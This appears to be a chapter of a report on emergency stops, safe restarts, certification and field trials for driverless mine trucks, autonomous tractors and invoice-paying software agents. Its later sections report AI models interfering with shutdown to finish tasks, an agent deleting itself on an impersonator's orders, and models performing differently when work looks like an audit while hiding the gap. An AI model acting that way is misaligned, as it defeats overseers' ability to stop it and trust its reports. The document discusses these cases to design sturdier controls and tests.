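A remote stop lets a person halt the machine from the control room or with a handheld device like those that workers at the Wilpinjong coal mine now carry near its dozers. It works only if somebody notices the danger and the signal gets through.

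The automatic stop on losing the radio link covers the case where it can't.

### Why standing still is usually safe

A safe state is the condition a machine enters when something goes wrong. For a truck or tractor, this is normally standing still with the brakes on, because most of the danger comes from the machine's movement and the work can be delayed. A sprayer must also shut its nozzles, because otherwise it can poison someone even while stationary.

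Many industrial processes have no such simple safe state. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of a chemical plant, where a sudden shutdown can cause the gas release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. A haul truck is closer to an escalator, which anyone can stop with a red button, though even then an abrupt stop can throw people off their feet.

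Somebody has to move a stranded truck, which brings people on foot close to a machine they would normally stay well away from.

### The trucks that moved as workers boarded

On December 29, 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage at a Western Australian mine failed. Two driverless trucks stopped, and the mine sent two operators to drive them away by hand. DMIRS, then the state's mines department, describes the incident in *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021).

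Two driverless trucks stopped because other vehicles near them had lost contact, and the control system was keeping the trucks out of the safety bubbles around those vehicles. The two trucks never lost contact themselves. Staff believed that every vehicle in the area had lost contact and that none of the driverless trucks could start again by itself, so they gave instructions to switch off the vehicles nearby.

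The operators were about to climb aboard when somebody switched off the last of those vehicles. This removed its bubble, which was the only thing holding the trucks. Both trucks resumed their last command, sounded two horn blasts and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks were in "exception" mode, in which a truck holds its brakes until the problem clears. They should have been in "suspended" mode before anyone approached. Lights on each truck showed its mode, but the operators didn't look at them. DMIRS suggested that earlier network faults might have made people less alert to the danger. The trucks' sensors didn't detect the people about to board.

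Nothing on the trucks had broken. Switching off a vehicle seems like a cautious thing to do, and here it removed the protection.

### Christmas Creek and Goonyella

A similar failure had happened ten months earlier at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine. On the night of February 11, 2019, a driverless truck was reversing when the wi-fi dropped out, and it stopped as it should. According to a news report that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, when the network returned, the truck's laser sensor detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed into the parked truck.

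Nobody was hurt. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed. *Not so autonomous*, a trade report, quotes her as saying that the company's driverless trucks had safely travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres. This is a good record, but it doesn't explain why the truck moved after detecting the obstacle. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think that communications between the truck and the control room failed in some way. They point out that the result could have been serious if an occupied pickup had been behind the truck.

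In August 2023, an excavator operator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland lowered the bucket and left the cab during a communications outage. Australia's Mining Monthly reported that the link returned while the operator was returning to the cab. A truck waiting to load then reversed into the excavator. The operator was unhurt. The state's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects, and his inspectorate told mines to review how they start up after an outage.

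### Stopped, paused and suspended

Someone on foot can't tell by looking whether a stopped truck will stay put or is about to leave. Mines use various names for these conditions, but that person needs to know what would make the truck move.

| Condition | What would make the truck move | Can a person approach? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The obstacle goes away | No |
| Paused | The fault clears, such as when the radio link returns | No |
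| Suspended | A person deliberately releases it | Yes, after checking that it really is suspended |

The truck needs to show which condition it is in, and the 2019 incident suggests that a light is not enough. A ground-level switch would be better, if it disabled driverless mode until the person who used it switched it back. DMIRS asked mines to define safe states that people in the field can recognise. It also suggested moving stranded trucks by remote control, so nobody would have to board them.

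A mine operator could instead suspend every truck after an outage and have a controller release each one, but this would cause a significant loss of production. A sensible compromise would be to let trucks restart by themselves only where the operator knows that nobody has entered the area on foot.

### Counting payments before a stop

A truck travels some distance before it stops, and software agents go on acting. The number of actions they complete is:

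actions before the stop = agents × actions per minute × delay in minutes

The invoice company's 200 agents each make half a payment a minute. If payments stop ten minutes after the first bad one, the agents will have made 200 × 0.5 × 10 = 1,000 payments in that time. If all of them are wrong and the company can't recall 2%, it loses 20 payments, or $10,000 at an average of $500 each.

| Delay | Payments made | Lost if 2% cannot be recalled |
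|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 6,000 | 120 |
| 8 hours | 48,000 | 960 |

The 2% is an assumption and would be too low for fraud, because a thief moves the money on quickly. The delay includes noticing the problem, which is likely to take longest, as well as waking the manager, logging in and waiting for the bank to act.

An AI monitor could stop the agents without waking anyone. But the one described earlier, which flags 1% of legitimate payments, would raise about one flag a minute. If every flag stopped all the agents, they would make very few payments. The monitor should hold each payment it flags and stop all the agents only when flags arrive much faster than usual.

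The holding period suggested earlier for the company's plan would help more. Even a one-hour hold would let the company cancel all 1,000 payments after a ten-minute delay and lose nothing.

### Cutting off access and halting queued work

The obvious emergency stop for an agent is to revoke its credentials. A bank will then refuse the agent's instructions, whatever the agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which revoking one credential also cancels every credential derived from it, including those an agent has passed to other agents.

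The company could also make the credentials expire unless renewed, like a truck's automatic stop. If credentials lasted five minutes, the agents could make at most 500 payments after renewals ended, even if nobody could reach them with an order.

Revoking an agent's credential doesn't necessarily stop work that another system has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a controller cancels a task, revokes its credential and sees the program exit. But a message from that task is already in a queue elsewhere, and another computer acts on it later. So the invoice company would have to empty the bank's queue of pending payments as well as lock the agents out.

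Zhu and Wang propose three possible results for a stop: the work has ended, it is still going, or its state is unknown. They would not let a system treat silence as success, however long it lasts. The operators in the 2019 truck incident needed the same rule, because they assumed trucks were safe without checking their condition.

The stop controls in common agent software are also weaker than their names suggest. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building and running agents. None reliably prevented every action after a pause, a cancellation or a time limit. Five could ask for approval before an action, but in all five, another action running at the same time could go ahead while the agent waited for an answer. Some frameworks also repeated finished work when they resumed, which for the invoice company would mean paying a supplier twice.

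Khan's tests show what the software permits, but the problem may be less common in ordinary use. In more realistic tasks, models tended to make changes one at a time, which avoided the approval gap. Some frameworks also avoided particular faults, so better design is possible. Khan's remedy is a separate gate meant to check every action, but it doesn't protect against actions that can bypass it.

### Undoing what the agents did

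A truck that stops in the wrong place can drive back. Some agent actions are just as easy to reverse, such as editing a private file that has a saved copy, but payments are harder. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes both completed financial settlements and archive deletions as actions that nobody can truly reverse, and warns against showing users an undo button that appears to do more than it can.

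The company can still compensate, for example by asking a supplier to return the money. *POLAR* (2026) traces current work on agents to a database method from 1987, the saga, which pairs each step of a long job with another that compensates for it. But compensating for a payment requires the recipient's cooperation, which a thief won't give.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how reversible their effects are. Excluding the safest class, which is mostly for reading information, more than half the tools fell into the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts made with AI help. When one author reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only about half the ratings matched, and nearly all the others moved towards "harder to undo".

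They also found that undoing a mistake can destroy good work. Restoring a file to its earlier version wiped out changes made since then. If the invoice company restored last night's supplier list, it could lose a correction a clerk made at eight in the morning.

Software that undoes actions automatically needs a cautious default for tools it doesn't know how to undo. The system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) assumes a tool has no side effects if it can't find a way to compensate for them, which would be dangerous for a bank transfer. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat an unfamiliar tool as irreversible. Few systems can undo outside effects. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, rollback was the rarest capability examined, and it was rarer still for effects such as payments.

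### When a sudden stop does harm

Stopping an agent partway through a payment can be worse than letting it finish, a problem with no equivalent when a truck stops halfway along a road. If the agent marks an invoice as paid but stops before instructing the bank, the supplier gets nothing and the company's records show no debt. If it instructs the bank first but stops before updating the records, the next agent may pay the invoice again.

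The company therefore needs two kinds of stop. In an orderly stop, each agent finishes its current payment and starts no more, which takes about two minutes and lets up to 200 more payments through. This suits a fault such as a changed bank form. In an emergency stop, the bank refuses everything at once, which leaves the status of up to 200 invoices uncertain. Checking them at three minutes each would take up to ten hours of staff time, but an emergency stop is worth that if the agents may be sending money to a thief.

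The agents should also have a bank login of their own. If they share one with payroll, revoking it could stop the staff's wages.

### Copies, and agents that don't cooperate

Stopping an agent is harder than stopping a mine truck, because a company that shuts down the agent's server may find the same agent running on another one. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and different firms usually control them. Stopping the model doesn't cancel the instructions it has already given. The bank is a better place to stop the invoice agents, because every copy has to go through it to move money.

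Many stop commands work only if the agent or the software around it complies. Perez cites experiments in which AI models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and in more realistic tests such resistance was among the less common kinds of misbehaviour. Still, an agent, unlike a truck, may have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, so the company shouldn't use a stop that the agent itself has to carry out.

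An agent can also obey the wrong person. In another case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. A stop control needs to check who is using it, or a fraudster could use it to disrupt the company.

### Restarting the agents

When the agents stop, people start working on the accounts themselves, just as the mine's operators walked up to the stopped trucks. Suppose the bank's connection fails at 2am and the agents pause. At 7am a clerk pays the most urgent suppliers by hand. At 7.15am the connection returns, and the agents resume from their last instruction and pay those suppliers again.

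The agents should therefore go from paused to suspended as soon as anyone starts correcting their work, and every screen that shows the invoices should say so. A safe restart would then take five steps:

1. Confirm with the bank that no payments are still pending.
2. Compare the bank's records with the company's, and settle every invoice that was in progress.
3. Discard the agents' unfinished instructions and have them read each invoice and its payment record afresh.
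4. Issue new credentials, so that a forgotten copy can't resume with the old ones.
5. Have a named person release two agents first, then the rest once their payments have proved correct.

Each payment should also carry a unique reference, which the bank would accept only once. That would catch a duplicate even if the agents skipped the third step.

The law gives little guidance on stopping an agent or restarting it safely. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but it doesn't define that state, and invoice agents probably don't count as high-risk. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty specifies who may allow a system to restart, or on what evidence.

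## Certifying the design and its updates

An emergency stop or obstacle sensor protects people only if it works when needed. Certification is a formal finding, by the manufacturer or an outside body, that a design meets a stated standard. One certification can cover thousands of identical tractors, which costs far less than inspecting every farm.

### Standards for mines and farms

For mines, the main international standard is ISO 17757, first published in 2017. It covers the whole autonomous haulage system, including positioning, maps, obstacle detection, the radio network and the supervisor's controls.

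The farm equivalent is ISO 18497, which ISO, the international standards body, rewrote in 2024. It has four parts:

- Part 1 gives general design principles and vocabulary, including how a machine should start up, warn people and respond to faults.
- Part 2 covers systems that protect people from collisions.
- Part 3 covers operating zones.
- Part 4 covers how to check that a machine follows the principles.

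ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) is deliberately general. It explains that farm machines and their functions are too varied for one set of detailed requirements, so particular machines need their own standards. It also leaves out the six levels of automation used for cars, because a tractor may steer itself while its driver controls the plough, and a single level would describe it badly.

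A maker that follows the standard therefore still has a lot to settle. In a comparison with EU law, ISO marks stopping, braking while travelling and pesticide spraying as "not covered" by Part 1. Other standards deal with many of these for ordinary machines. The comparison refers to a 2006 directive, which a new EU regulation will replace in January 2027.

### How rarely a safety function may fail

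Functional safety is the engineering practice of showing that a safety function, such as braking for a person, fails rarely enough. ISO 13849 gives a method for machinery in general, and ISO 25119 adapts it to tractors and farm machines.

Under ISO 13849, an engineer assesses how badly the machine could hurt somebody, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. The answers determine the performance level that the safety function must reach, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). The engineer then meets that level with reliable parts, duplicate circuits and automatic fault checks.

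| Performance level | Average running time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 to 333,000 hours |
| c | 333,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10 million to 100 million hours |

At level d, the chance of a dangerous failure in any hour is between one in ten million and one in a million. If a mine has 50 driverless trucks that each work 6,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 300,000 hours a year, and the mine should expect a dangerous failure of that one function every 3 to 33 years. Such a failure leaves people unprotected, but it injures someone only if a person is in the truck's way before it detects the fault and stops.

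Engineers can calculate these rates because they know roughly how often relays, valves and sensors break. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards mostly control how programmers write and test it.

A performance level also doesn't measure how well a working sensor recognises people. A tractor with level d controls could still run over a child lying in tall wheat because its camera, though working properly, missed the child.

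### How well a tractor must detect people

Kernazitskas, the California safety engineer who evaluated Monarch's petition, found in 2022 that ISO 18497 provided general principles but no specific benchmarks. He wanted an advisory committee to discuss, among other things, how well a machine must detect people in its path.

He was writing about the 2018 edition, but the new one only partly fixes the problem. ISO now has an annex on obstacle detection performance, but it is informative, meaning that it offers guidance a maker can meet the standard without following.

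The sharpest criticism comes from KAN, a German commission in which employers, workers, governments and accident insurers agree positions on safety standards. Its *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) concludes that current assistance systems do not detect people reliably enough to protect them from a driverless machine. The commission wants detection to cover children and people with impaired ability as well as workers. It also wants the tractor's safety system to detect the implement behind the tractor and prevent the tractor from moving if the combination is unsafe.

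KAN notes that at least half of accidents on manually operated farm machinery happen while people climb on or off, and it expects automation to reduce them. Its criticism is limited to assistance systems, which are optional aids that help a driver notice people. A purpose-built protection system might do better. KAN gives no test results to show how far short the present systems fall, but it is right that an aid designed for an attentive driver can't simply replace the driver.

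A high detection rate may still be inadequate. According to Kernazitskas, Monarch provided data showing that its driverless tractors detected workers thousands of times a month. If there were 3,000 encounters a month and the tractors detected 99.9% of them, they would miss three people a month. Most misses would probably be harmless, because the person would be some way off and the sensors could still detect them as the tractor approached. But if there were one dangerous encounter an hour, the tractors would have to miss fewer than one person in a million to match level d.

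German manufacturers had started work on this before KAN published its position. *Rechtliche Grundlagen* (Hipp and Hummel, 2024), a presentation for the engineering industry's association, VDMA, described a task force that would measure detection directly. Each result would be the probability that a given sensor, running given software, detects a given object at a given distance in a given test. Hipp and Hummel argued that the purpose is to protect people, not specifically to detect them. A tractor that stops for anything the size of a person doesn't need to identify the object.

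Hipp and Hummel also reported that European manufacturers were drafting a standard specifically for autonomous soil-working and aimed to deliver it to ISO in 2025. This reasonably addresses the complaint that the general standard is vague. It does less to address KAN's objection, because a plan to measure detection doesn't show that today's sensors detect people well enough.

### Driving at dummies in France and Japan

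France and Japan already test driverless farm machines. NARO, Japan's agricultural research organisation, wrote the Japanese tests. INRAE, a French research institute, developed the French tests, called ARPA, with robot manufacturers. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025) compared the two sets of tests in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*.

| | Japan | France |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for a person | A standard obstacle representing a seated person | The same obstacle, plus a heated child dummy that stands or lies down |
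| Bad weather | No separate test | Fog and rain in a special chamber |
| Staying in the operating zone | A rectangular field of at least 1,000 square metres; simulated ridges for rice transplanters | An irregular field with sharp corners, and a planned path that crosses the edge |
| Lost communications | Tested | Not one of the four protocols |

The French tests are better evidence of whether a machine detects people, because a child lying between orchard rows is much harder to detect than an upright obstacle. They leave out some cases KAN asked for, such as an adult kneeling in everyday clothes. The Japanese tests cover a lost control signal, which matters as much as detecting people if the supervisor depends on a handheld stop button.

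A test in which the machine stops for a dummy in each of a few positions shows that it can detect the dummy, but measuring how often it would fail to takes many repetitions. Piovaccari and colleagues found no internationally recognised certification process, so a manufacturer that passes in one country may have to start again in another. An OECD working group has been exploring a common test code, but Hipp and Hummel list voluntary testing among its principles.

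### The EU's new machinery rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will make some of this compulsory from January 20, 2027. The first published text gave the date as January 14, and IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists the correction.

The European Union's regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work in its travel and working area without an operator's permanent interaction. Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone with protection around the edge or detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles, and it must do both if the risk assessment calls for it.

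Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor can use this function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, while doing so. The machine must not be able to run when the function is off. The visibility requirement is a good rule for a tractor because it prevents someone from restarting the machine without looking.

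A machine designed to operate with some autonomy must not take "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". Its safety software must be identifiable at any time. The machine must be able to keep a log of the software version and any intervention for five years after each upload of safety software. Data on how a software-based safety system made its decisions must be kept for a year. Authorities can request these records, but only to check whether the machine complies.

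Makers assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that an outside body must always assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and another is machinery that contains them.

Much depends on the word "self-evolving", which on a plain reading covers a vision system that keeps learning in the field but not one that its maker has trained and then frozen. The frozen system would probably go on a second list, which includes devices that detect people. The regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, whose Department for the Economy says in its *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) that makers can assess products on that list themselves if they follow a suitable harmonised standard (one that the EU recognises as a way of meeting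 its law).

Piovaccari and colleagues read the requirement more broadly, so that autonomous machines with machine learning and AI-based safety systems also need outside certification. Their reading would be safer, because a system that has stopped learning can still fail to detect a child. But a manufacturer that wants to avoid an outside assessment has a reason to prefer the narrow reading.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Machinery Regulation so that it will contain all the main technical requirements for safety systems that use AI. These systems could otherwise have come under both the regulation and the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the examples of an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people. The European Commission has to add the AI-specific requirements, which must apply by August 2, 2028. Until machinery standards for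 AI are ready, makers can use standards written for the AI Act. The UK government expects few machines to qualify as high-risk AI for now.

CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) argued for a delay on behalf of farm-machinery makers and other industries. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, industry wanted the cybersecurity rules, including the five-year software log, postponed until December 11, 2027, and the AI rules postponed by at least 24 months. The consultancy's list of amendments, updated in late July 2026, includes neither delay. The amendment does postpone the most detailed AI requirements, but the rules on zones, detection and supervision still start in January.

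### Retesting after an update

A certificate describes a machine as it was tested, but a later software update can change how the machine behaves. After such an update, a mine's commissioning test results are evidence about software the mine no longer uses.

The usual remedy is regression testing, repeating the tests that the old version passed. A mine operator updating its haul trucks would want to repeat at least the tests of braking, lane-keeping and response to lost communications, first in a closed area and then with a few trucks. It should keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

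In Western Australia, a small software fix probably doesn't count as a substantial change, which needs 45 days' notice, so the mine and the manufacturer have to decide how much testing to repeat. If they repeat too little, they may miss a new fault, but requiring a month of testing for every fix would leave known faults in place for longer.

Most farmers can't do this kind of testing because they don't have a test field or a child dummy, so the tractor maker has to test each update before release. The maker may be able to update thousands of machines overnight, so it should send the update to a small group first.

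EU law also covers changes made by people other than the manufacturer. According to *EU Machinery Regulation*, by the certification company Nemko Digital, anyone who modifies a machine in a way its maker did not foresee takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a full new assessment, if the change affects the machine's compliance with safety requirements. This could apply to a firm that fits a driverless kit to an old tractor. The rule is sensible because the tractor's original maker never tested the combination.

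### Certificates on offer for software agents

The company with 200 invoice agents could already buy or ask for several kinds of assurance. One is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in 2023. An auditor checks whether a company has policies and risk assessments for its AI and has made specific people responsible for it, much as other auditors check how a factory manages quality.

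AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is closer to a product certificate. It is specifically for agents and covers areas such as security, reliability and accountability. Testers review documents and also try to make the agent misbehave. Its creators also intend insurers to use it.

In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards, covering topics such as security and how an agent proves its identity. European standards bodies are writing standards to support the AI Act. The European Union has postponed the act's high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's list of codes for approving outside assessors puts "Agentic AI" in a catch-all category for emerging technologies. That code authorizes an assessor to examine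 agents but doesn't specify what a safe agent must do.

| Scheme | What it certifies | What the invoice company still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | Whether its agents pay the right suppliers |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's safeguards, partly by testing them | How often the agent would go wrong on this company's invoices |
| NIST's agent work | Nothing; it supports standards and guidance | Whether a particular agent follows them |
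| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems, once the rules apply | Almost everything, because invoice agents probably aren't high-risk |

These schemes are useful because an auditor would quickly find that a company has no record of who may change its agents' instructions, and a company without that record is likely to have other problems. But none of the schemes provides a figure like the one behind a performance level.

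### Why an agent has no failure rate

If a payment to the wrong account counts as a dangerous failure, an agent at the lower limit of level d would make one such payment in a million hours. At 30 payments an hour, that is one in 30 million payments. All 200 agents together would make one about every 625 nights.

No developer can currently show that a language model is this reliable at paying invoices. Observing 30 million payments would take the company 625 nights, and it would probably have changed the model several times by then.

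More testing would not completely solve the problem, because an agent's failure rate depends on what arrives in its inbox. An agent might pay a million ordinary invoices correctly and then accept a new kind of forgery every time it sees one. A brake valve's failure rate stays fairly steady under known conditions, and nobody is looking for conditions that make it fail. But a fraudster can send variations of an invoice until one works, then send that one to every company that uses the same model.

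The range of tasks also makes agents hard to certify. A test body can list most of what an autonomous plough does, but users can ask a general-purpose agent to pay a bill, negotiate a discount or rewrite a contract, and no list of tests could cover everything. A certificate for "office work" would therefore be nearly worthless. An assessor should instead certify an agent for a defined task with defined tools, as the EU's machinery rules do for movement.

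### Certifying the controls around the agents

Functional safety assigns a performance level to each safety function, which is better than assigning one to the whole agent. On a tractor, the level applies to a function such as stopping, not to the software that chooses the most efficient route. The invoice company's equivalents are the bank's list of approved payees, the spending caps and the hold on each payment.

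These controls are ordinary programs with narrow functions. An assessor could submit thousands of payments to unapproved accounts and confirm that the bank refused every one. The result would still hold if the company changed the model but not the controls.

A payee list won't catch an invoice from an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. To catch that, the agent has to compare the invoice with the delivery record.

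For that part of the job, an assessor could report results in the form the German manufacturers want for sensors, stating how often this model, with these instructions and tools, rejected this type of forged invoice in this test. A 98% rejection rate would be much less impressive than a performance level, but the company could use it to decide how many payments a person should check.

### When the model changes

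Developers replace models often, sometimes several times a year. A certificate for an agent should name the model version, the instructions and the tools, and should lapse when any of them changes.

Retesting is much easier for the invoice company than for a mine. The company could keep 10,000 old invoices with known answers, mix in some forgeries, and run them all through the new version while it is disconnected from the bank. The 200 agents would finish in 100 minutes at their normal speed, so there is little excuse for skipping the test.

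If the company tests the agents with the same forgeries every time, somebody may adjust the instructions until the agents catch only those. An outside assessor should keep some examples secret and add new ones as fraudsters change their methods.

The company also has to know when the model changes, and it depends on the developer to tell it. The July 2026 amendments offer a partial precedent. If another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the European Union requires the original provider to share technical documents, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and to give access for testing. The provider can avoid this by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The invoice agents probably fall outside the rule anyway, so the company's contract should include similar terms and require advance notice of new versions.

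If the company gives the agents a new tool or rewrites their instructions, it should have to reassess them, as someone who modifies a machine must, because the developer has tested neither change.

### When a model performs differently in a test

Every test described so far assumes that the agent will behave in ordinary work as it did in the test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had broken this assumption by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers had to write that software, but a language model may come to behave differently in different settings without anyone intending it.

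A model might compare invoices with delivery records carefully when its instructions describe the work as an audit, but skip some comparisons when they describe an ordinary night's payments. Its reports would look the same either way, so nobody reading them would notice.

The model could have learned, without any plan to cheat, to take more care with work described as an audit if its training happened to reward thoroughness more often in such work.

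An assessor should worry that the apparent purpose of the work changed how well the model did it, and that the model hid the difference. A test score might therefore be too high or too low for the same agent at work. The newer model also had a problem the older one lacked, so a company relying on the old model's certificate would have had no warning. These results don't show that the model recognised a certification test and cheated on it, and paying a stationery bill is unlikely to raise ethical doubts.

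An assessor could look for such a gap by giving the agents the same invoices twice, described once as an audit and once as a normal night's work. The forged invoices that the company plants to check its reviewers could also test the agents during live work. If the agents catch 98% of forgeries in the audit and 85% on an ordinary night, the assessor should withhold the certificate until somebody can explain the difference.

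## Running trials and reading the safety record

If a model may behave differently in a test, the best evidence about it is a record of ordinary work. But someone has to let a machine or agent do that work before anyone knows how safe it is. California allows this through the experimental variance, a temporary exemption from a safety rule. Any employer in the state may apply for one under Cal/OSHA's variance policy, *P&P C-18* (1987).

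### California's trial of driverless tractors

In August 2021, Cal/OSHA granted Monarch Tractor a five-year variance covering two fields. The Robot Report named the participating vineyards as Wente and Crocker & Starr, and quoted Monarch's chief executive, Praveen Penmetsa, on the safeguards. The tractors could go no faster than three miles an hour without a driver, and extra protections came on whenever a person was within 10 metres. A camera above the hitch would stop the tractor and cut power to the implement if anyone came close to it.

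A union appealed the variance, and the parties settled in 2023. In the meantime, Monarch reported more than 1,300 hours without an accident, injury or close call, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022).

No workers entered the two fields during the trial, so it produced no data on how safe the tractors were around workers. Monarch had told the state that its tractors detected workers thousands of times a month. Those detections presumably came from other farms or from the people running the trial.

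Even the data the trial did produce are in doubt. When the Cal/OSHA Standards Board met in November 2024, Dave Harrison, one of its labour members, said the data had turned out to be inaccurate for "a multitude of reasons", which he didn't explain. Harrison had been sceptical of the trial from the start. Without his reasons, it is impossible to tell whether the errors made the tractor look safer or more dangerous than it was.

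The company then failed. Monarch laid off 97 workers on November 19, 2025, according to The Mendocino Voice, and left its headquarters the following April. Caterpillar bought the business, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics (*Caterpillar Buys Autonomous Electric Tractor Firm Monarch*). After the collapse, Cal/OSHA told Cal-OSHA Reporter that the variances remained in place for the time being. Their five-year term ended in August 2026, and neither the agency nor the farm press appears to have reported final results or an extension.

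One user's account is much less favourable than Monarch's. Farm Equipment's *Monarch Tractor shuts the doors* relays an interview with Patrick O'Connor, a Californian winemaker who had tested the tractor for three years. He called it dangerous in self-driving mode and said it hit his vines instead of following the rows. His vineyard was apparently not part of the official trial. One customer's complaint doesn't prove the tractor was unsafe, but a trial should have a way to record such complaints, because a tractor that hits vines could also hit a person.

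Agtonomy, which fits driverless systems to other makers' tractors, applied for a variance in January 2025, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. Late that year, Monarch was still the only company to have been through the process. After Monarch's collapse, Cal/OSHA was evaluating two more variances, probably including Agtonomy's. No decision on Agtonomy's application appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so the company may have been waiting for almost two years.

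California can process variances in bulk when it knows the equipment well. The state's standards board handles several hundred requests a year, most of them about elevators (Cal-OSHA Reporter, 2025). Driverless tractors are harder because nobody has agreed on what evidence an applicant should provide.

### How much a clean record proves

Monarch's 1,300 hours sound reassuring, but simple arithmetic shows how little they could prove. Suppose a machine has the same chance, p, of failing in each of n trials. Its chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual method is to find the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

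(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper 95% limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur by chance less than one time in 20.

If each hour is treated as a trial, 1,300 hours without an accident are consistent with one accident every 433 hours. A farm that ran the tractor ten hours a day could therefore have an accident every six weeks. The 500-hour stages that Monarch proposed in its petition would have provided even weaker evidence, since 500 hours without an accident are consistent with one every 167 hours.

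A maker would need three million hours without a failure to show that a safety function fails dangerously no more than once in a million hours, the minimum requirement for performance level d. The whole GUSS fleet of orchard sprayers had worked about 500,000 hours by August 2025.

A trial with one failure can still support a safety claim. The failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the machine needs about 60% more runs to support the same claim. A regulator should decide in advance how many more runs a failure requires, or a company may be tempted to explain the failure away and keep counting.

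### What the machine met

The formula depends on what counts as a trial. To learn whether a tractor stops for workers, a regulator should count its encounters with workers. There were none in Monarch's two fields, so no number of hours there could show whether the tractor would stop.

In his slides for California's advisory committee, *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, Wisconsin safety researcher John Shutske treats hours without an injury as only a start. He would also ask what the machine detected during those hours, how its safety functions responded, and what the conditions were when it had a close call or avoided one. He also wants to know whether the difficult conditions in a trial resemble those on real farms.

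Suppose one tractor works 5,000 hours in empty wheat fields and another works 200 hours among grape pickers, meeting someone 20 times an hour. The first has 25 times the hours, but it has met nobody, so its record doesn't show whether it stops safely for people. If the second stopped properly in all 4,000 encounters, it probably fails in no more than about one in 1,300, though that rate might still be too high for a crowded vineyard.

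The trials that put nobody at risk also provide the least information. Eric Berg of Cal/OSHA told the Standards Board that small, slow machines were ideal for collecting data because they could work close to people with much less chance of seriously hurting them. Nola Kennedy, a board member, preferred to start with jobs such as spraying and tillage, where few people are nearby. Her plan would protect workers from pesticide sooner, but it would repeat the main weakness of the Monarch trial. Berg's plan would produce better data on encounters with people, but a sensor that works on a slow 500-pound robot may not detect someone early enough for a tractor moving at eight miles an hour to stop.

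Regulators could also use evidence from elsewhere. Supporters of a rule change wanted Cal/OSHA to combine Monarch's data with trials in other states instead of waiting until 2026. Agri-Pulse reported that Shutske pointed the committee to Carnegie Mellon University's study of an autonomous tractor in a Florida orange grove, which had confirmed that the tractor followed its path, detected obstacles and monitored itself accurately. Igino Cafiero of John Deere suggested that simulations could fill some of the gaps. Shutske thought the main obstacle to using out-of-state data was whether Californians would trust it. That is partly a political question, but evidence does transfer better between similar jobs. A Florida orange grove is much more like a California one than like a strawberry field full of pickers.

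### Eleven per cent or ninety

Mines have plenty of data, since their driverless trucks have shared roads with crewed vehicles for years. The difficulty is in reading it.

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examined 998 safety incidents involving haul trucks at one Western Australian mine that began operating in 2013. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, crewed trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven, and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11% fewer.

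That difference is small and could be due to chance. Even if the 998 incidents were split evenly between the two kinds of truck, which would allow the most precise comparison, the true difference could plausibly range from 21% fewer incidents for driverless trucks to 1% more. The range would be wider if incidents came in clusters, such as several slides on one wet night.

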